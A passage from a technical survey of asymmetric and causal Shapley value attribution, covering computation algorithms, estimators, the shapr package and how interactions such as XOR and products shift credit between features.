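An order can also make exact calculation feasible when computing the symmetric value is not. Companeetz and colleagues prove this for Naive Bayes distributions, in which one root feature is the parent of all the others and the others are independent given the root. Under these distributions, computing symmetric conditional Shapley values is #P-hard even for models that depend on a single feature. #P is a class of counting problems, and the hardest of them have no efficient algorithm unless P = NP.

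The asymmetric values are easier because the root always comes first. Its credit is v({root}) − v(∅). Once its value is fixed, the remaining features are independent, so their credits are ordinary Shapley values for independent features, which can be computed efficiently for decision trees, for example. By the theorem, the asymmetric values are tractable for a family of models exactly when the symmetric ones are tractable under independence. They are therefore still hard to compute for general neural networks, for which the independent case is already hard.

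The result also requires the Naive Bayes network to serve as the causal graph. Companeetz and colleagues caution that arrows in a probabilistic network need not represent causes. If the other features cause the root, the fast calculation gives Shapley values for the wrong causal graph.

For other graphs, they put two allowed orderings in the same equivalence class for a feature if the same set of features precedes it in both. Each class requires only two evaluations of v. Their algorithm for finding and counting the classes applies to rooted trees, in which every feature except the root has exactly one parent. A feature's ancestors always precede it and its descendants never do, so its classes differ only in which features from unrelated branches precede it.

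Suppose A causes B and D, B causes C, and D causes E. The six allowed orderings fall into three classes for C, according to which features precede it: A and B; A, B and D; or A, B, D and E. The weights of these classes are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, respectively.

A rooted tree with l leaves and depth h has at most h^l + 1 classes per feature. Because the exponent is the number of leaves, a shallow tree can still have many classes, contrary to what Companeetz and colleagues conclude. A root with 20 children, for example, has 2^19 = 524,288 classes for each child. A chain has only one class per feature. The computation for Naive Bayes is efficient because the children are independent, not because there are few classes.

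The savings can still be large. A version of *Child*, a standard test network, simplified by removing some arrows, had 7.41 × 10¹¹ allowed orderings but only about 2,003 classes per feature on average. Finding all the classes took less than a second. The classes depend only on the graph, so an analyst can reuse them after retraining the model.

### Sampling orderings

For a general graph, we can draw allowed orderings at random and average the marginal contributions. Companeetz and colleagues give an error guarantee for outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose the sampler's distribution is within ε₁ of uniform, measured by the sum of absolute differences in probability, and each estimate of v(S) is within ε₂ of its true value. Then, with high probability, a number of samples proportional to 1/ε₂² keeps the error to at most a constant times (ε₁ + ε₂).

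The guarantee concerns absolute error, so small credits can have large relative errors. On *Child*, 1,000 orderings gave an average relative error of about 8%, with the largest relative errors on very small credits. Drawing those orderings took 1.1 seconds, and drawing 30,000 took 10.8 seconds.

Building an ordering from the front, by choosing with equal probability among the features whose predecessors are already in place, does not generally sample the allowed orderings uniformly. In the bike example, this method would put weekend first half the time, although it comes first in only one of the three allowed orderings. The credits would be 31.5, 32.25 and 14.25 instead of 31, 32 and 15.

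The correct procedure chooses each feature with probability proportional to the number of allowed orderings that continue from that choice. Counting these orderings is intractable for general graphs, but Companeetz and colleagues give an exact method for polytrees, which are graphs with no loops even if we ignore the direction of the arrows. It works well if no feature has many neighbours. For other graphs, they use a known random-walk method that takes polynomial time but can be slow. If the features are ordered in layers, shuffling them within each layer is enough.

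Priority weights make some allowed orderings more likely than others. To sample from their priority-aware distribution, Lee and colleagues use an adjacent-swap Metropolis–Hastings sampler. A sampler of this type starts from an allowed ordering and repeatedly proposes exchanging two neighbours. It rejects any exchange that breaks a precedence. Otherwise it accepts with probability

min( 1, p(new ordering) / p(current ordering) )

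and keeps the current ordering if it doesn't accept. The constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1 cancels, so nobody has to compute it.

Swapping the features in positions t and t + 1 changes only which features make up the first t. As before, let M_t be the set of those first t features that could come last among them. For this distribution, the ratio is the average weight in M_t before the swap divided by the average weight in M_t after it.

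In the bike example, suppose weekend has a weight of 3 and the other features have a weight of 1. Swapping the last two features in the ordering (season, temperature, weekend) changes M_2 from temperature alone, with an average weight of 1, to season and weekend, with an average weight of 2. The sampler accepts this swap with probability ½, which matches the ratio of the two orderings' probabilities, 60% and 30%. Each swap needs at most one new value of v. But successive orderings are very similar, so the sampler needs more of them than it would with independent draws.

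### Estimating v(S)

The methods above require v(S). Jullum and colleagues divide estimators of conditional values into Monte Carlo and regression methods. A third option is to refit the original model on each set of features.

| Method | How it estimates v(S) | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Draws the absent features given the known ones and averages the model's outputs | Unrealistic rows if the feature distribution is wrong |
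| Regression | Predicts the model's output from the known features | A regression too rigid for the shape of v |
| Refitting | Predicts the real outcome from the known features | Explains a collection of new models |

Monte Carlo methods differ in how they model the features. A Gaussian distribution is fast to use but can't represent data with several clusters. Another method reuses training rows that resemble the known values, but it works badly when there are few such rows. Conditional inference trees can handle a mix of numerical and categorical features but need a new tree for each set of known features. A variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to generate missing features, covers all the sets with one model.

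Fitting a separate regression for each set of known features also takes a lot of compute as the number of sets grows. With six features and all orderings, there are 62 sets besides the empty and full ones. A single surrogate regression can replace the separate ones if its inputs also indicate which features are known, but it then has to learn every set at once.

Refitting gives the same values as the conditional value function if every fitted model is optimal. Van de Wiel and colleagues show how it fails otherwise in the simulation where a gene G acts partly through a disease state D with a quadratic effect. Their model fits a smooth curve for D and straight lines for the other features. When D is left out, the effect of G should become curved, because G also stands in for D², but the refitted model still fits a straight line for G.

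We can work out the error from the simulation's equations. The average outcome is 2, and the expected outcome given G alone is

2/3 + G + (4/3)·G²

At G = 2 this equals 8, but the best straight line predicts 4. If G comes first, its credit should be about 6, but refitting gives it 2. More data would not correct this error. Allowing a curve for every feature would correct it but make the estimates more variable.

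To handle high-dimensional data in the cancer study, van de Wiel and colleagues summarized 500 genes by 10 principal components when modelling how the genes relate to the other features. If the genes were absent, they drew values for the components and used the full gene profile of the patient whose components were closest, so the model always received a real profile. The 10 components captured only about half of the variation in gene expression, but using 20 did not change the results qualitatively.

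Analysts can compare estimators of v(S) without knowing its true value by averaging the squared difference between f(x) and the estimate over rows and sets. This score, called MSE_v, equals the estimator's error plus a constant that is the same for all estimators. A lower score is therefore better, but it doesn't show how close the estimate is to the truth. The score is also unsuitable for choosing between conditional and causal value functions, because the conditional expectation minimizes it by definition, so even a perfectly estimated causal value function can score worse.

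### What shapr needs from the user

The R package *shapr* implements these Monte Carlo and regression methods, and a Python version calls the R code. The user supplies the model, the rows to explain, training data, an estimation method and a value for v(∅), usually the average outcome in the training data. Three other settings determine the kind of attribution.

| Setting | What the user specifies |
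|---|---|
| asymmetric | Whether to use only sets that respect the order |
| causal_ordering | The features or groups of features, in layers from causes to effects |
| confounding | For each layer, whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within it |

Setting *asymmetric* to true has no effect if *causal_ordering* is empty. Specifying confounding selects the causal value function, which works only with the Monte Carlo methods, but asymmetric conditional values work with all methods. The order must consist of layers, so the user can't put season before temperature and leave weekend unconstrained.

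The package's bike-rental example has seven features in three layers: the long-term trend, two seasonal variables, and four weather variables. This order allows 20 of the 128 feature subsets. Olsen reports that computing symmetric conditional values for 144 days took 6.6 seconds with the Gaussian method, 7.4 with separate boosted-tree regressions, and 33.8 with conditional inference trees. Conditional inference trees had the best MSE_v, but the differences were small compared with the scores' standard deviations.

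Causal values take longer to compute because the package draws absent features layer by layer. Jullum and colleagues recommend the Gaussian method or a related copula method if either suits the data, and the autoencoder if not. For asymmetric values, van de Wiel and colleagues provide an extension, GeneSHAP, that computes the exact weights on allowed sets and includes their importance sampler.

### Algorithms for do-Shapley values

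Do-Shapley values explain the real outcome Y, so each v(S) is the expected outcome of an intervention. The original approach derives a separate formula, called an estimand, for each set S and fits models for its terms. In the salary example, the expected salary after setting education is found by taking the expected salary for people with that education at each age, then averaging over the ages in the workforce. Deriving and fitting an estimand for every set is impractical.

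Parafita and colleagues instead train one causal model that follows the known graph and reproduces the observed data. To estimate v(S), they fix the features in S, simulate the others from causes to effects and average the outcome. If the effect is identifiable, any model with the right graph and the right distribution of observed data gives the same value, even if its mechanisms differ from the real ones. In their simulations, models that fitted the data better also gave more accurate credits, and a linear model did poorly.

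They also avoid separately evaluating sets that must have the same value. If A causes B and B causes Y, setting A makes no difference once B is set, so v({A,B}) = v({B}). Their Frontier-Reducibility Algorithm removes from each set every feature whose paths to the outcome all pass through other features in the set. The program stores the value of the remaining, irreducible set and reuses it. With 100 features and 1,000 sampled orderings, this reduced the run time from 25 minutes 20 seconds with an ordinary cache to 21 minutes 14 seconds.

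The algorithm saves no computation when every feature affects the outcome directly. This is the case when the outcome is the output of a fitted model that uses every feature, so the algorithm usually doesn't speed up the calculation of ordinary causal Shapley values.

Witter and colleagues use irreducible sets to compute exact do-Shapley values. Their algorithm starts with all the features and works down to smaller sets, visiting each group of equivalent sets only once. The run time is proportional to the number of irreducible sets, which for n features ranges from roughly n, for a chain, to 2^n. If there are too many, a boundary sampler uses each evaluation on a group it hasn't yet visited. The result is exact once the sampler has covered every group. In tests on causal graphs learned from real datasets, the error at that point fell to the limit of machine precision, while standard estimators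 remained noisy even with twice as many evaluations. These tests treated the learned graphs as correct, so they measure the accuracy of the calculation, not of the causal claims.

Their proof that the n single-feature checks are enough also removes the risk of a check failing late in the calculation. Parafita and colleagues had suggested checking each set as the calculation reached it, so one failure near the end would have invalidated everything calculated before it.

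### Choosing a route

The number of allowed or irreducible sets is a better guide to running time than the number of features. The cutoffs below are rough because a single evaluation of v may take microseconds or minutes.

| Problem | Suitable route |
|---|---|
| Up to about 12 features or groups | List the allowed sets and use exact weights |
| More features, in small layers | The same, since few sets are allowed |
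| Rooted tree with few leaves | Equivalence classes |
| Large general graph | Sample orderings uniformly and store each v(S) |
| Priority weights | Adjacent-swap sampler |
| do-Shapley, sparse graph | Check single-feature effects, then use irreducible sets |
| do-Shapley, dense graph | Check single-feature effects, then use the boundary sampler |

If estimating v(S) takes most of the computation, grouping related features reduces the computation in every row, as long as the analyst doesn't need separate credits within a group.

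## Interactions that send credit to the wrong feature: XOR, products and squares

Even an exact calculation can credit the wrong feature, because a cause placed first in the order gets no credit for synergy with its effects. XOR, which returns 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match, is the clearest example because its inputs are informative only in combination.

### XOR with independent inputs

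Suppose a base station and a phone each run version 0 or version 1 of a protocol, and a call drops whenever the versions differ. Let X1 be the station's version and X2 the phone's. The two are independent, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the model f = X1 XOR X2 predicts dropped calls perfectly. We want to explain a dropped call in which the station ran version 1 and the phone ran version 0.

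| Known features | Expected output |
|---|---|
| None | ½ |
| X1 = 1 | ½ |
| X2 = 0 | ½ |
| Both | 1 |

The marginal, conditional and causal value functions all give these numbers because the inputs are independent. The first feature to join contributes nothing, and the second contributes ½. Putting X1 first therefore gives X1 a credit of 0 and X2 a credit of ½, while the symmetric credits are ¼ each.

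In a causal graph, neither of two independent inputs comes before the other, so a distal order allows both orderings and also gives each input ¼. The credits of 0 and ½ appear only if the analyst orders the inputs by time, for example because the operator configured the station before the phone joined the network. An order in time is therefore not enough to justify a causes-first attribution.

The symmetric credits alone don't show whether an interaction is synergistic or redundant because, as *InstaSHAP* (2025) points out, the Shapley value splits both kinds evenly. The credits are also ¼ and ¼ for the copied feature in the background section, where either input is enough to determine the output.

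Heskes and colleagues use XOR to argue that asymmetric values are unstable. They add an arrow from X1 to X2 with a strength of zero, which leaves the data unchanged. The symmetric credits don't change either, but the asymmetric ones jump from ¼ and ¼ to 0 and ½, or from −¼ and −¼ to 0 and −½ in rows where the output is 0. The same jump appeared when they trained neural networks on samples of 100 data points instead of using the exact XOR function.

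Analysts who would never draw an arrow of zero strength still often have to decide whether to include a very weak one. With XOR, this decision moves about a quarter of a point of credit even when the link is close to zero. With redundancy, a mistake about a weak arrow has only a small effect. In the earlier model f = 2·x2, let the expected value of X2 given x1 be α·x1. At x1 = x2 = 1, putting X1 first raises its conditional credit from α to 2α, which is a small change when α is close to zero.

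### XOR with a causal link

Now suppose the phone usually adopts the station's version, so that X2 equals X1 with probability 0.8. Calls then drop 20% of the time, and we again explain a dropped call with X1 = 1 and X2 = 0.

Knowing the station's version leaves the expected output at 0.2, because the phone fails to match 20% of the time whichever version the station runs. Observing only the phone's version also leaves it at 0.2. Setting the phone's version raises the expected output to 0.5, because this cuts the link to the station, which still runs either version with equal probability.

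| Value function and orderings | Credit to X1 | Credit to X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional or causal, X1 first | 0 | 0.8 |
| Conditional, both orderings | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Causal, both orderings | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Marginal, X1 first | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Marginal, both orderings | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The zero in the first row holds for any strength of the link, because the station's version alone carries no information about whether the phone will match it. The marginal value function gives X1 some credit when it comes first, but only because it draws the phone's version independently of the station's, which creates more mismatches than occur in the data.

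Heskes and colleagues prefer the symmetric causal credits when the link is weak, because both approach ¼ as its strength approaches zero. However, these credits can be hard to interpret. For a call that went through with both devices on version 0, they are −0.25 for the station and +0.05 for the phone. The phone's credit is positive although its version matched the station's, because setting the phone's version first breaks the link and raises the expected risk of a dropped call from 0.2 to 0.5. The credit averages this increase with the reduction from 0.2 to 0 that occurs when the station's version is set first.

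### AND, and why single rows can mislead

The logical function AND returns 1 only if both inputs are 1. If the inputs are independent fair coins and both equal 1, the expected output is ¼ when neither is known, ½ when one is known and 1 when both are known. With X1 first in the order, X1 receives ¼ and X2 receives ½, whereas symmetric Shapley values give each ⅜. X1 is credited only for the increase from knowing it alone, and the further ¼ that the combination adds goes entirely to X2.

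The product of two independent fair coins with values −1 and 1, which is XOR on a different scale, shows that features can matter together without mattering separately. Martin and Haufe use coins with values 0 and 1 to make this point, but their example doesn't work as printed because that product is AND, and learning that X1 = 1 raises its expected value from ¼ to ½.

The effect of an order can also reverse from one row to another. If both inputs to AND are 0, the expected output falls from ¼ to 0 once either is known. The input that comes first gets the whole −¼ and the other gets nothing, as with redundant features, even though the coins are independent.

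The sign of a dividend can mislead in a single row. For XOR with independent coins, the dividend of the pair is +½ when the output is 1 and −½ when it is 0. The two inputs together are equally informative in both cases, and the sign only shows whether the output is above or below its average. To tell redundancy from synergy, we need a measure that averages over rows and doesn't depend on the direction of the change.

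### Measuring the interaction by variance

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, develop such a measure. One of their applications is mobile networks, where a base station's configuration affects load and interference, which affect radio channel quality and finally the user's experience. Engineers want an explanation of a poor connection to identify the earliest cause in this chain.

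Since local credits average to zero over the data, Kelen and colleagues replace the expected output v(S) with its squared error, (t − v(S))², where t is the actual outcome. If the model predicts the expected outcome accurately, the average squared error is the variance of the outcome T that remains once the features in S are known. The reduction in variance measures the predictive power of S:

L(S) = Var(T) − E[ (T − E[T given X_S])² ] = Var( E[T given X_S] )

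The interaction between two features is the difference between their joint predictive power and the sum of their separate powers:

W(X1; X2) = L(X1, X2) − L(X1) − L(X2)

A negative W means that redundancy dominates, and a positive W means that synergy dominates. In a fixed order, each feature's contribution equals its own predictive power plus its interaction with all the features before it:

contribution of i = L(i) + W(i; P)

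Here P is the set of features that precede i. The first feature has no predecessors, so it gets exactly L(i). Later features get the credit for any synergy they have with it.

Kelen and colleagues give three examples in which this produces counterintuitive results. Example A is any outcome that two features determine together but that is independent of each feature separately, such as XOR. In Example B, X1 and X2 are independent standard normal variables and

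T = (2·X1 + 2·X2)² = 4·X1² + 8·X1·X2 + 4·X2²

Given X1, the expected outcome is 4·X1² + 4, since the middle term averages to zero and X2² averages to 1. The variance of X1² is 2, so X1 explains 16 × 2 = 32 of the outcome's variance. The total variance is 128, because 2·X1 + 2·X2 is normal with variance 8 and the variance of its square is 2 × 8². That leaves 96 for X2. Example C uses the same variables, but the outcome is their product.

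| Outcome | X1, placed first | X2 | Interaction W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example A, with XOR of two fair coins | 0 | ¼ | ¼ |
| Example B, (2·X1 + 2·X2)² | 32 | 96 | 64 |
| Example C, X1·X2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In Example B, the second feature gets three times as much credit as the first, although swapping the two would leave the formula unchanged. The difference of 64 is the variance of the term 8·X1·X2, which depends on both features.

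A product doesn't always cause such a large imbalance. In Example C, both features have a mean of zero, so knowing one of them doesn't help predict the sign of the product. If both instead have mean μ and standard deviation 1, each alone explains μ² of the product's variance, and the interaction still adds 1. The first feature's share is 0% for μ = 0, 33% for μ = 1 and 47% for μ = 3. Products of quantities that vary little relative to their means are nearly additive, so their order hardly matters.

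### When redundancy hides synergy

The features in these examples are independent, so a causal graph wouldn't impose an order on them. Kelen and colleagues also give a version with a causal link, where X2 = X1 + 2·Y, Y is an independent standard normal variable, and T = (X1 + X2)². They note that the contributions match those in Example B and call them incorrect. With X1 first, the split is indeed 32 to 96.

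But the reason for the split is different. X2 now contains X1 and alone explains about 103.7 of the 128. The interaction W is 128 − 32 − 103.7, or about −7.7, so the features are redundant on balance. X1 gets 32 because it comes first, and would get only about 24.3 if it came last. By the paper's criterion, the order works as intended here, because it moves credit from the descendant to the ancestor.

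W still includes some synergy, even though its total is negative. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, call this quantity "cooperative impact" and split it into two parts. They find the best prediction that adds one function of X1 to one function of X2. The interaction contributes the variance that this additive prediction misses, and the rest of W comes from the dependence between the features. In the version with the causal link, the interaction adds about 10.7 to W and the dependence subtracts about 18.3.

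In one of their examples, the effects of correlation and interaction cancel exactly. The outcome is X1 + X2 + √6·X1·X2. Both features are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ½. Each feature alone explains half of the variance, and together they explain all of it. W is therefore zero, as it would be for the sum of two independent features. Each feature gets half the credit in either order, so the interaction cannot be detected from these numbers.

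### Does an ancestor always gain by going first?

Frye and colleagues remark, when discussing their census experiment, that placing ancestors first gives them at least as much credit as they get from symmetric Shapley values. They add that an ancestor gains credit only if it predicts a later feature that the model uses directly.

With two features, X1 gets L(X1) if it goes first and L(X1) + W if it goes last, so its symmetric credit is the average, L(X1) + ½·W. Going first therefore changes its credit by −½·W relative to the symmetric value, so the remark holds when redundancy dominates (W < 0) and fails when synergy dominates (W > 0).

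If the features are independent, W equals the contribution of their interaction, which is a variance and so can't be negative. In that case, going first never increases a feature's credit for explained variance, and reduces it whenever the features interact. This is the opposite of what the remark implies.

The remark also fails when global credit is measured by accuracy instead of variance, as Frye and colleagues do. Their accuracy is the average probability that the model assigns to the correct class. For a binary outcome and a model that has learned the true probabilities, the gain in this accuracy is exactly twice the reduction in variance. With XOR of independent coins, accuracy is ½ until both inputs are known, then 1. The input that comes first in the order therefore gets 0, while its symmetric credit is ¼.

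The remark can fail even for a model without interactions. In an example from König and colleagues, a student's exam points equal 4 for doing the homework plus 2 for attending a review session. Half of the students do the homework, and a quarter of those attend the session, compared with three-quarters of the other students. Homework alone explains 2.25 of the variance in points, attendance alone explains none, and the two together explain 3.

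Attendance alone does not predict the points, because students who attend gain 2 points from the session but are less likely to have gained 4 from the homework. If doing the homework makes students less inclined to attend, homework is the ancestor and goes first. It then gets a credit of 2.25, less than its symmetric credit of 2.625, even though homework predicts attendance and attendance directly affects the points.

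### Why no single order works for both

Reversing the order fixes XOR in the sense that the earlier input now gets credit. In the dropped-call example with independent inputs, putting X2 first gives ½ to X1 and 0 to X2. But if X2 is an exact copy of X1, the same reversal moves all the credit from the source to the copy.

Mixing the two orders doesn't solve the problem either. The table compares the copied feature, in a row where both values are 1, with the XOR example. Each cell lists X1's credit, then X2's.

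| Probability that X1 goes first | Copied feature | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | ½, 0 | 0, ½ |
| 75% | ⅜, ⅛ | ⅛, ⅜ |
| 50% | ¼, ¼ | ¼, ¼ |
| 0% | 0, ½ | ½, 0 |

For every mixture, X1's credits in the two examples add up to ½. An analyst who wants X1 to get the full ½ as the source of a copy and an equal share of ¼ in XOR would need a total of ¾, so no mixture gives both.

*Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) divides what two features explain into a unique part for each, a redundant part that either can supply, and a synergistic part that requires both. The symmetric Shapley value gives each feature its unique part plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy. In a fixed order, each feature still gets its unique part, but the first gets all the redundancy and the second gets all the synergy. An analyst who puts the root cause first to give it the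 redundancy therefore also gives the synergy to its descendant.

Both parts can occur in the same model. König and colleagues consider two binary features that each equal 1 half the time and match 75% of the time. The outcome is

8·(X1 OR X2) − 1 = 4·X1 + 4·X2 + 4·(X1 XOR X2) − 1

where OR returns 1 if at least one input is 1. Without the XOR term, each feature would explain 9 alone and both would explain 12, so putting X1 first would give credits of 9 and 3. The XOR term adds 3 to the joint predictive power and nothing to either feature's own. The credits become 9 and 6, which means that X2 receives the whole contribution of the XOR term.

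An alternative to fixed orders is a rule that splits synergy evenly and assigns redundancy to the descendant, but this rule isn't linear. For a single prediction, it splits positive dividends evenly and gives negative ones entirely to X2. It produces the desired credits in both examples, ½ and 0 for the copied feature and ¼ and ¼ for XOR.

The dropped call shows this when the rule is also applied to the model 1 − f, which predicts that a call will go through. For 1 − f, the expected output is ½ until both versions are known and then falls to 0. Its dividend is −½, so X1 gets 0 and X2 gets −½. Adding the credits for the two models gives ¼ for X1 and −¼ for X2. Both sums should be 0, because the two models always add up to 1 and a constant model has no credit to distribute. Under the rule, both devices would be reasons for a high probability of dropping, but only the phone would be a reason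 for a low probability of going through, although these are the same prediction.

*Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) restates the result that the Shapley value is the only linear attribution that splits every dividend evenly among the features it involves. A linear rule that splits synergy evenly must also split redundancy evenly, because reversing the sign of a game reverses the sign of its credits.

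Choosing the order by the sign of W instead would treat f and 1 − f alike, since both have the same variance. But the order would then depend on the model, so linearity would fail.

### A missed root cause or a misread number?

Kelen and colleagues consider ASVs highly effective when synergy is absent, but conclude that the method is not always reliable for root-cause analysis, where the root cause is an upstream feature. In the example with independent versions, an engineer who sees a credit of 0 for the station will probably examine only the phone, although changing the station's version would also have saved the call.

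Companeetz and colleagues write that ordered credits can be more faithful to the data-generating process. They illustrate this with a feature that depends deterministically on another, which is a case of redundancy. The XOR example limits their claim, because both inputs play the same part in producing the outcome and the ordered credits do not show this.

A defender of the ordered values can reply that, as Frye and colleagues define them, they measure only what each feature adds to those before it. By this definition, 0 and ½ are correct. Learning that the station ran version 1 did not change the expected risk, and then learning the phone's version determined the risk. The mistake would be to read the 0 as evidence that the station's version didn't matter.

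This defence is sound, but it gives up the idea that the feature with the most ordered credit is the root cause. Choosing the other version for the station in advance would have left the risk at ½. But if the station had run the other version and the phone had stayed on version 0, this call would have gone through. Ordered credit suits a forecast made before the phone's version is known, whereas in a fault investigation we usually want to know what would have saved the call that failed.

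The ordered credits are easier to defend when the phone normally copies the station. The risk of a dropped call is 20% whichever version the station has, and this call dropped because the phone did not copy the station as it usually does. Giving the phone the full credit of 0.8 identifies where the process departed from normal. Attribution to noise terms makes this departure explicit.

A zero of this kind can be desirable. In Martin and Haufe's breakfast example, carbohydrate intake, like the first input to XOR, is informative only in combination with another input and gets no credit when it comes first. They call this result correct because breakfast doesn't cause diabetes. In the XOR example, though, the station's version does help determine whether the call drops. The value function has the same pattern in both cases, so we need causal knowledge to judge whether the zero correctly describes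 the world. As a description of the fitted model, the zero is misleading in both cases, because changing either input can change the output.

This also qualifies van de Wiel and colleagues' case for ordered values as an "honest importance metric" for genes. In their cancer data, placing genes before tumour stage raised the genes' contribution, which suggests that redundancy outweighed synergy. But suppose a gene raised the risk of relapse at one stage, lowered it by the same amount at another equally common stage, and did not affect stage itself. Knowing only the gene would not change the predicted risk, so an analyst who placed it first would give it no credit, even though doctors would need it to predict relapse at either stage.

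## Detecting such interactions and limiting their effect

A feature that gains credit by joining later is involved in a synergy, so an analyst can look for the problem by computing a pair's credits in both orders. With two features, moving feature 1 from first place to second changes its credit by

[ v({1,2}) − v({2}) ] − [ v({1}) − v(∅) ] = m({1,2})

which is the pair's dividend. Feature 2's credit changes by the same amount when it makes the same move. In the two-feature bike example, season's credit falls from 30 to 10, so the dividend is −20 and the features are redundant. In the dropped call with independent versions, the station's credit rises from 0 to ½, which means synergy.

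If the features in a set T are already known, the change for features i and j is

v(T ∪ {i,j}) − v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T ∪ {j}) + v(T)

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, call this the discrete derivative. It is the sum of the dividends of the pair and of every set formed by adding members of T to the pair. For temperature and weekend in the three-feature bike example, with the season known, it is 178 − 160 − 145 + 130 = 3, a slight synergy.

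When the order is fixed, the check requires an additional estimate. For season and temperature, this is the expected prediction given temperature alone, which a causes-first calculation does not include.

### From one row to the whole dataset

The sign of a dividend can be misleading in a single row, so the two-order check is only a first screen. Applying the check to explained variance instead gives W, which is positive when synergy dominates.

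Each W requires three models: one for each feature and one for both. An analyst should measure their errors on held-out rows, because a model with two inputs can fit noise that neither single-input model can, which tends to make W too high on the training data. Poor models also distort W. A single-feature model that is worse than it could be understates that feature's predictive power and creates the appearance of synergy where there is none. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) recommends repeating such analyses with several types of model, because the results depend on what each type can represent.

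W can be zero when synergy and redundancy cancel, so a third comparison is necessary. The analyst fits an unrestricted model and a GAM to the same two features. The gap in explained variance is what the interaction carries. König and colleagues prove that, for the best possible models,

W = Var(f − g) − 2·Cov(g1, g2) − Var( E[g1 given X2] ) − Var( E[g2 given X1] )

where f is the unrestricted model and g = g1(X1) + g2(X2) is the GAM. The first term is the gap. The last two measure how well each feature predicts the other's part of the GAM, and they can only lower W. The covariance can push W either way.

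Kelen and colleagues give an example of two features for which all this matters. Their Communities and Crime data describe 2,215 US communities with 124 features, and the target is the rate of violent crime. The two features are the share of residents aged 12 to 29 and the share of men who have never married. Their correlation is 0.79, so one would expect them to be largely redundant.

| Model | Age alone | Never married alone | Both | W |
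|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 7.58% | 9.22% | 22.70% | +5.90 |
| GAM | 7.58% | 9.22% | 10.83% | −5.97 |

The percentages are shares of the variance in crime rates. With age first, the unrestricted models attribute 7.6 points to age and 15.1 to marital status, so marital status looks twice as important. The GAMs attribute 7.6 points to age and 3.3 to marital status. The remaining 11.9 points belong to the interaction, so most of the variance credited to marital status in the unrestricted models is explained only by the two features together.

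### Why an additive model helps, and when it doesn't

Kelen and colleagues recommend applying ordered attribution to GAMs and support this with two theorems. In Theorem A, they prove that if two features are independent, the predictive power of the best GAM on both equals the sum of their separate powers. The proof starts from the fact that a predictor h reduces the variance of the outcome T by 2·Cov(T, h) − Var(h). If h = h1(X1) + h2(X2) and the features are independent, Var(h) = Var(h1) + Var(h2), so the reduction splits into one part for each feature. The best h1 is then the same whether or not X2 is present, so the order of the features does not affect the attribution.

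With the GAM, both features' credits become zero for XOR and for the product of two mean-zero features. For (2·X1 + 2·X2)², each feature gets 32, and the remaining 64 of the variance is assigned to neither. Using the GAM removes the synergy from the credit of the feature that joins last but adds none of it to the credit of the root cause (here an upstream feature). Kelen and colleagues report the synergy as a separate interaction term.

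Theorem B covers dependent features. If F1 and F2 are the two parts of the best GAM on both features, then W computed with GAMs satisfies

W ≤ −2·Cov(F1, F2)

To see why, write the variance reduction of F1 + F2 as

[ 2·Cov(T, F1) − Var(F1) ] + [ 2·Cov(T, F2) − Var(F2) ] − 2·Cov(F1, F2)

Each bracket is the predictive power of that part alone, which can't exceed that of the best predictor from the same feature. Subtracting the two separate powers therefore leaves at most the covariance term. When the two parts are positively correlated, W is negative, and putting the ancestor first moves credit toward it as intended.

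If the parts pull in opposite directions, the theorem permits a positive W. Kelen and colleagues' Example D is an extreme case. A and B are independent standard normal variables, and

X1 = 0.1·A + B, X2 = 0.1·A − B, T = A

Adding the features cancels B, so T = 5·X1 + 5·X2 exactly. Each feature alone explains about 1% of the variance in T because most of its own variance comes from B, but together they explain all of it. Even in a linear regression, whichever feature comes first gets about 1% of the credit and the other gets about 99%. The bound doesn't help here, because −2·Cov(5·X1, 5·X2) is 49.5 and W is 0.98.

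Kelen and colleagues call this example unnatural and did not find a similar case in their data, but milder versions are less unusual than they suggest. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) describes a feature x1 = s + d, which combines a signal s with a disturbance d, and a second feature x2 = d, which records only the disturbance. A linear model recovers s as x1 − x2. Statisticians call x2 a suppressor, and Martin and Haufe treat carbohydrate intake in their breakfast example as one because it helps a model correct the glucose reading. König and colleagues found a related pattern in data on 6,496 wines. Sugar makes wine denser, but sugar and density have opposite effects on the quality score, and these effects cancel out unless a model has both features.

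The theorems require every value v(S) to come from a GAM, so it is not enough for the model being explained to be one. Suppose a third feature X3 records whether the call dropped, and the model returns X3. That model is additive, but X1 and X2 together determine X3, so under the conditional value function the order X1, X2, X3 gives credits of 0, ½ and 0 for a dropped call. Fitting a separate GAM for each set S gives 0, 0 and ½ instead, because no sum of a function of X1 and a function of X2 predicts XOR.

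### How common and how costly the interactions are

Kelen and colleagues computed W for all 7,626 pairs of features in Communities and Crime. W was positive for a large portion of the pairs, meaning that synergy outweighed redundancy, and most of these positive values disappeared with GAMs. Counting positive values understates how common interactions are, because W can be negative for a pair that interacts. But the test set contained only about 220 communities, so some small positive values are probably noise.

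Theorem B also exposed an error in the paper's own model fitting. In data on air pollution in five Chinese cities, some pairs had a positive W with GAMs but no negative covariance, which the theorem rules out. The single-feature models had been poorly trained, and replacing them with the single-feature parts of the two-feature GAMs removed the anomalies.

The accuracy lost by using a GAM varies widely. The table shows the share of variance explained on test data. In the grouped versions, features can interact within a group but not across groups.

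| Dataset | Single features | Random groups | Groups by meaning | Unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 59.4% | 62.6% | 61.4% | 62.0% |
| Air pollution | 16.7% | 26.6% | – | 37.5% |
| Superconductors | 82.3% | 88.1% | – | 90.2% |
| Garment workers' productivity | 38.5% | 42.4% | – | 44.7% |
| Mobile network | – | – | 52.8% | 55.8% |

For air pollution, the plain GAM loses more than half of the explained variance, so an attribution based on it would leave out most of what the features explain. For crime, the loss is under three points. The random groups score higher than the unrestricted model on crime, which suggests that differences of about a point in that row mean little.

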